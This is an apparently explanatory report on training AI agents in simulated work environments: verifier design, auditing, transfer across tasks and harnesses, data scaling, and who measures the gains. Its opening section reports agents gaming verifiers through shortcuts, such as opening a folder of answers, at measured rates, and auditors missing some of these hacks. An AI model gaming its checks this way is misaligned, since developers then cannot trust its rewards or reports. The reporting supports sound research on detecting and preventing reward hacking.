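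The hard part of writing a verifier is blocking shortcuts while still accepting all valid work, since a verifier that rejects everything can't be fooled. Zeng and colleagues tested this by removing the three checks on repairs. Without them, Opus 5's cheating with the code in view fell further, to 57.5% of attempts instead of 63.1%, but its honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. Training with these verifiers would have taught a model that much of its correct work was wrong.

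A repaired verifier can accept every known solution and still reject valid work. In one task, which asked for a command-line image classifier, a repair narrowed the list of files that reach the verifier, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A fresh agent then wrote a valid program that failed because one of its two files was not on the list. The repairing agent added the missing file and kept the new protection. One fresh attempt can catch only some of these mistakes. On the SETA tasks, the full method still reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success from 92.5% to 84.5%.

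Auditors can also share the blind spots of the models they audit. Xiaomi runs this risk by having an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 grade the professional tasks. Using another company's model as the auditor may help. Zeng and colleagues found that verifiers hardened by an OpenAI model also held up better against Claude and Gemini, which is reassuring. But GPT-5.6 Sol determined which successful attacks counted as hacks, so the figures omit any that it misclassified as honest work.

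A developer can estimate how much an auditor misses by planting shortcuts, as Roth and colleagues did with their folder of answers. If the auditor flags 60 of 100 rollouts that open the folder, d is about 60% for that kind of shortcut. On the invoice task, that is too low for cancellation alone to make honest work earn more reward on average than the shortcut. The estimate may not carry over to subtler shortcuts, such as a persuasive but irrelevant footnote, which leave no record of a forbidden file being opened.

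## What agents learn, and how far it carries over

A developer can close every known shortcut and still not know what an agent learned from the tasks it passed legitimately. Suppose an agent trains on the furniture wholesaler's accounts until it finds every unpaid bill. It may have learned to reconcile accounts, or only that this company keeps its bills in one folder and its payments in one database. To find out, the developer has to test the agent on work that was not part of its training. Improvement on such work is called transfer, and it is stronger evidence of general skill the more the test differs from the training tasks.

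| What changes in the test | Example for the wholesaler's agent | What an improvement can show |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Another supplier's account at the same company | The agent did not just memorise answers, but it may have memorised the company |
| The environment | Another company's accounts | It learned something about the job |
| The profession | Contracts in a data room | It learned general habits, such as searching before answering |
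| The harness | The same accounts, with different tools | Its skill does not depend on one set of tools |
| Simulation to real work | An actual accounts department | The training is useful to someone |

An outside benchmark usually changes several of these at once. If the score rises, the training has carried over, but if it doesn't, the developer can't tell which change caused the failure.

### How quickly gains shrink with distance

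Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, directly measured how much performance drops outside the training environment. They used five environments: a web shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in all five.

Training greatly improved the models' performance on unpractised tasks in the same environment, but little of this carried over to other environments. After training only on the shop's easy tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Averaged over the five training runs, the same model gained 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others.

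Training in the grid world lowered the model's score in the shop from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the model may have come to rely on the list. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model improved in the shop after the same training. Training on a mixture of environments gave a better balance of performance.

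These models were small, and most of the environments were games. More of what an agent learns may carry over between two office jobs, which have more in common than a grid world and a shop.

### Corecraft

Mehta and colleagues randomly split tasks from Corecraft, Surge AI's simulated seller of PC parts, into 1,000 for training and 150 for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task and one pass through the training set. The reward was the share of rubric criteria met, but the Corecraft scores below count only tasks on which the agent met every criterion.

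| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service at another shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL (simple function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |

After training, the model solved about 17 more of the 150 held-out tasks. Those tasks use the same company, records and tools as the training tasks, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with Corecraft. Mehta and colleagues compared rollouts from before and after training and found that the trained model applied constraints more carefully. For example, when asked for orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket, it compared the dates explicitly, while the original model did so inconsistently. Applying constraints carefully would help in many jobs.

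The Toolathlon result is better evidence of transfer. Toolathlon's tasks include managing server clusters and grading coursework, which have little to do with PC parts. It also checks results by execution, so an agent couldn't raise its score just by learning what Corecraft's model judge scores highly. The trained model passed 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training. It took more turns per task, 33 compared with 28.

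But the trained model's general ability is weaker than its Corecraft score suggests. On Corecraft's held-out tasks, it beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.5%. On Toolathlon, it ranked between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored only 7.2% on Corecraft.

### Mercor's run on legal, banking and consulting tasks

In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Brendan Foody described training GLM 4.7 on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks with about $500,000 of compute. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The compute came to about $280 per task, far below Mechanize's estimate of $2,400. At $2,000 each, the price Foody used as an example, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute.

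The rise is large, but it is hard to say what the model learned. A model that starts at 4.7% may be failing for basic reasons, such as not opening the right files, and its score can rise quickly once it stops making those mistakes. WorkForge raised one model's score from 5.0 to 21.3 on the same benchmark by fine-tuning it on tasks from a different source. Foody also doesn't explain how Mercor separated the test tasks from the training tasks. If both used the same data rooms, the result would show only that the model can handle new tasks in a familiar environment.

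Foody said that the training generalised "incredibly well" to GDPval and to APEX v1, an earlier Mercor benchmark without data rooms, and produced nominal gains on some others. He gave no figures for any of these gains, though they would be better evidence of transfer than the gain in corporate law.

### Generated environments and the limits of easy practice

Training on Agent World Model's generated services improved an 8-billion-parameter model on three outside benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues split two of the benchmarks by difficulty, the gains were much larger on short tasks. On BFCLv3, the model's score rose by 26.7 points on tasks needing few function calls, 15.3 on medium ones and 1.1 on the hardest. On customer service, the gains were 9.3, 6.2 and 4.5 points, in the same order. Much of what the model learned seems to have been how to make single calls correctly.

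The model also became worse on BFCLv3's hallucination tests, where its score fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think their reward for correct tool calls caused the drop, because it always encouraged the model to use a tool and penalised refusals. The scores of the smaller and larger models they trained hardly changed.

EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 generated environments, shows why a single outside benchmark isn't enough. Training on it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's customer-service score from 26.4 to 39.4, above Agent World Model's 33.5, but lowered its BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues, who are competitors, suspect that the existing tasks used to build EnvScaler overlap with the customer-service benchmark. They haven't shown the overlap, but it would produce this pattern.

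### What $2.6 million bought Xiaomi

According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, improved from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks. The training cost $2.6 million, with about 44% spent on rollouts, about 44% on updates to the model, and the rest on grading. If the 30 steps in the published timeline are the whole run, it used about 750,000 rollouts, at a total cost of roughly $3.50 each.

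The smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, gained more for less. Its score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million.

Most of the new model's improvement over the old one came before reinforcement learning. The previous generation's Pro model scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, and the new model was already about 39 points higher when this training started. By then, Xiaomi had pretrained the new model, trained it further on agents' rollouts and other data, and briefly fine-tuned it. Anyone who compared only the released models would wrongly attribute the gains from these earlier steps to the reinforcement learning environments.

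### Training in several harnesses

Xiaomi's engineers worried that a model trained in one harness would learn habits that fail in others. Production harnesses such as Codex are hard to train in because they add many instructions that the reward doesn't measure. So the engineers wrote four small harnesses with interchangeable parts and trained the model in all of them. They tested it in Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, which it had not used in training. Its average pass rate on DeepSWE in these three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between its pass rates in familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed.

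They repeated the experiment with their 9-billion-parameter model and published results for each harness. The table gives the average gains from reinforcement learning, calculated from those results.

| Coding benchmark | Gain in the four training harnesses | Gain in the three others |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Xiaomi's own benchmark | 7.4 points | 3.9 points |

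So between half and nearly all of the gain carried over. But reinforcement learning did not make this model less sensitive to its harness. Before any of Xiaomi's training, the model's SWE-bench Verified scores with its best and worst harnesses were 24.2 points apart. Supervised fine-tuning cut the gap to 6.8 points, and reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

Xiaomi also doesn't report how the version it trained in a single harness performed in the other six, so readers can't tell how much the variety of harnesses contributed. The concern about training in only one harness is reasonable, since models that WorkForge's developers fine-tuned on one harness's rollouts did better in that harness.

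### Beam's 100 million rollouts

Reflection's run was far larger. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 graphics processors. It kept nearly one million of the several million tasks it started with, so it averaged roughly 100 rollouts per task.

The number of rollouts used in training is a poor guide to a model's score. Beam scored 41% on DeepSWE, well below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which seems to have used less than 1% as many rollouts. The comparison is imperfect because the two models started from different levels, many of Beam's tasks were maths and science questions, and the companies may have used different versions of the test.

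Beam's run is more informative about transfer between fields, because Reflection trained the model on only some subjects for part of it. From 26% to 52% of the way through, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming. Its software engineering scores stayed level, so it did not forget that work, but training on the other subjects apparently did little to improve it. From 52% to 65%, the model trained only on software engineering, and its scores in mathematics, science and coding did not fall.

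The results for web research are more hopeful. Beam's reinforcement learning run included no search or browsing tasks until it was 83% complete. By then, the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, had already risen from 50.1 to 57.9. Reflection says this demonstrates generalisation. That is probably right, but the model had learned to imitate examples from all the training fields before the run, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a skill it already had.

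### More environments, more tasks or more attempts

None of these runs shows which factor mattered. For example, Wang and colleagues compared 10, 100 and 526 generated environments, but each environment came with about ten tasks, so the number of tasks may have grown too.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the ingredients separately. They measured error as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted the formula

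L = K × D^(−α) + L∞,

where D is the amount of one ingredient, K a constant and L∞ the error that remains however much of it the developer adds. A larger α means that the ingredient helps more. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and coding:

| Ingredient | α | Cut in the removable error when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task in each environment | 0.11 | 7% |

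Extra compute doesn't explain this order. He and colleagues kept the number of rollouts and updates the same when they added environments or tasks. Only adding rollouts used more compute, and that helped least. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field they tested. Two runs with identical compute but different mixes ended 14 percentage points apart.

How new environments differ from existing ones also matters. In the mathematics runs, all environments were variations on one Python tool, which might or might not keep variables between calls. For other fields, He and colleagues distinguished three kinds of variety. In the wholesaler example, these would mean adding another company's accounts, changing how the accounting software works, and putting new invoices into the same system. Doubling the first kind cut the removable error by about 26%, the second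 by 18% and the third by only 5%.

Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. This is a problem for a supplier that spreads the cost of one expensive replica over thousands of tasks. In their survey of simulated text environments, Li and colleagues likewise conclude that gains from adding environments level off quickly if the environments are too similar.

Based on their results, He and colleagues recommend that a developer with ten times the compute use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many rollouts per task and a model 1.8 times as large. They estimate that this makes training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the usual practice of mainly adding rollouts. Their results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and don't cover finance or law. A simulated workplace that lawyers spend days building also costs far more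 than a generated one, so the best mix for legal training may contain fewer environments.

Variety can even make up for a smaller dataset. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems spread across four environments. The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set covered. The sets also differed in source, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

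In experiments by Xi and colleagues, agents usually did better when they trained on easy tasks before hard ones than when the two were mixed. Generated tasks can also be too hard for agents to learn much from. The models trained on Agent World Model never solved about a quarter of its tasks.

The evidence on compute is less clear. Reflection reports that Beam kept improving with no sign of a plateau. But Reflection also changed the mix of tasks five times and added harder software tasks near the end, so the improvement could have come from more training, better tasks or both.

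### Who measures the gains

Surge AI built Corecraft, trained the model on it and ran the tests. Mercor sells training tasks and also publishes the leaderboard on which its customers compete. Foody said that customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor sets the price and number of tasks by working backwards from what that lead is worth to them. As with the suppliers in China that sell data for their own benchmarks, a higher score does not necessarily mean a more useful agent.

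This doesn't make the results false. Companies that build environments are also best able to run such experiments, and Surge AI tested its model on benchmarks from other organisations. But a buyer should give those outside results much more weight than a gain on the seller's own test.

Even without a commercial motive, a developer's own tests tend to be close to its training tasks. For example, reinforcement learning raised the scores of Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model by an average of 10.2 points on four internal benchmarks, which follow the same distribution as the training tasks, and by 5.9 points on seven public ones.

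Public benchmarks can also be too close to the training tasks. Reflection removed training tasks that shared too much text with its tests. Its method compares overlapping runs of seven characters, and the company acknowledges that it can miss paraphrases and translations. A legal training task with the same trap as a test task but different names and amounts could pass such a filter, and the agent would then be tested on a familiar problem.

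An agent can also learn the style its grader prefers. If a model judge rewards confident summaries and neat tables during training, a similar judge will probably reward them during testing. WorkForge's larger gains on layout than on reasoning are consistent with this, though layout may simply be easier to learn. A developer could check for real improvement by having professionals compare work from before and after training without knowing which is which.

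Controlled comparisons between professions are even rarer. The obvious experiment would be to train one copy of a model on finance, one on law and one on both, with the same compute, and test all three in both fields. Xiaomi came close by training separate versions of its small model on coding, cybersecurity, knowledge work and visual design, but it published each version's scores only for its own field.

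Xiaomi counts Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, among its general benchmarks, so it presumably ran the test on the version trained on office tasks. That version's score rose from 37.1 to 52.8, a bigger gain than on office tasks. The result comes from one attempt per task, but it suggests that habits learned from working on documents can help with quite different work.

### From benchmarks to real work

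JobBench, among the closest tests to real work in these reports, consists of workflows that experts in each field would most like to hand over to AI. Imitating a stronger model raised the score of Xiaomi's small model from 2.6 to 18.3, more than twice the gain from the reinforcement learning that followed. On AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications, imitation added 25.3 points and reinforcement learning added 2.8.

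These benchmarks still use prepared files and fixed criteria. In a real accounts department, the useful measurements would be how often staff accept the agent's work, how long they spend correcting it and how many errors turn up months later. Surge AI, Mercor and Xiaomi report benchmark scores but none of these measurements.

Reliability probably matters more in an office than on a leaderboard. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten or fewer steps before a person intervened. Newer agents probably work longer alone, but someone still has to decide when to trust them. Corecraft's training nearly doubled the share of Toolathlon tasks that the model passed in all three runs, but only to 17.6%, so an employer who gave the model similar work would have to check nearly all of it.
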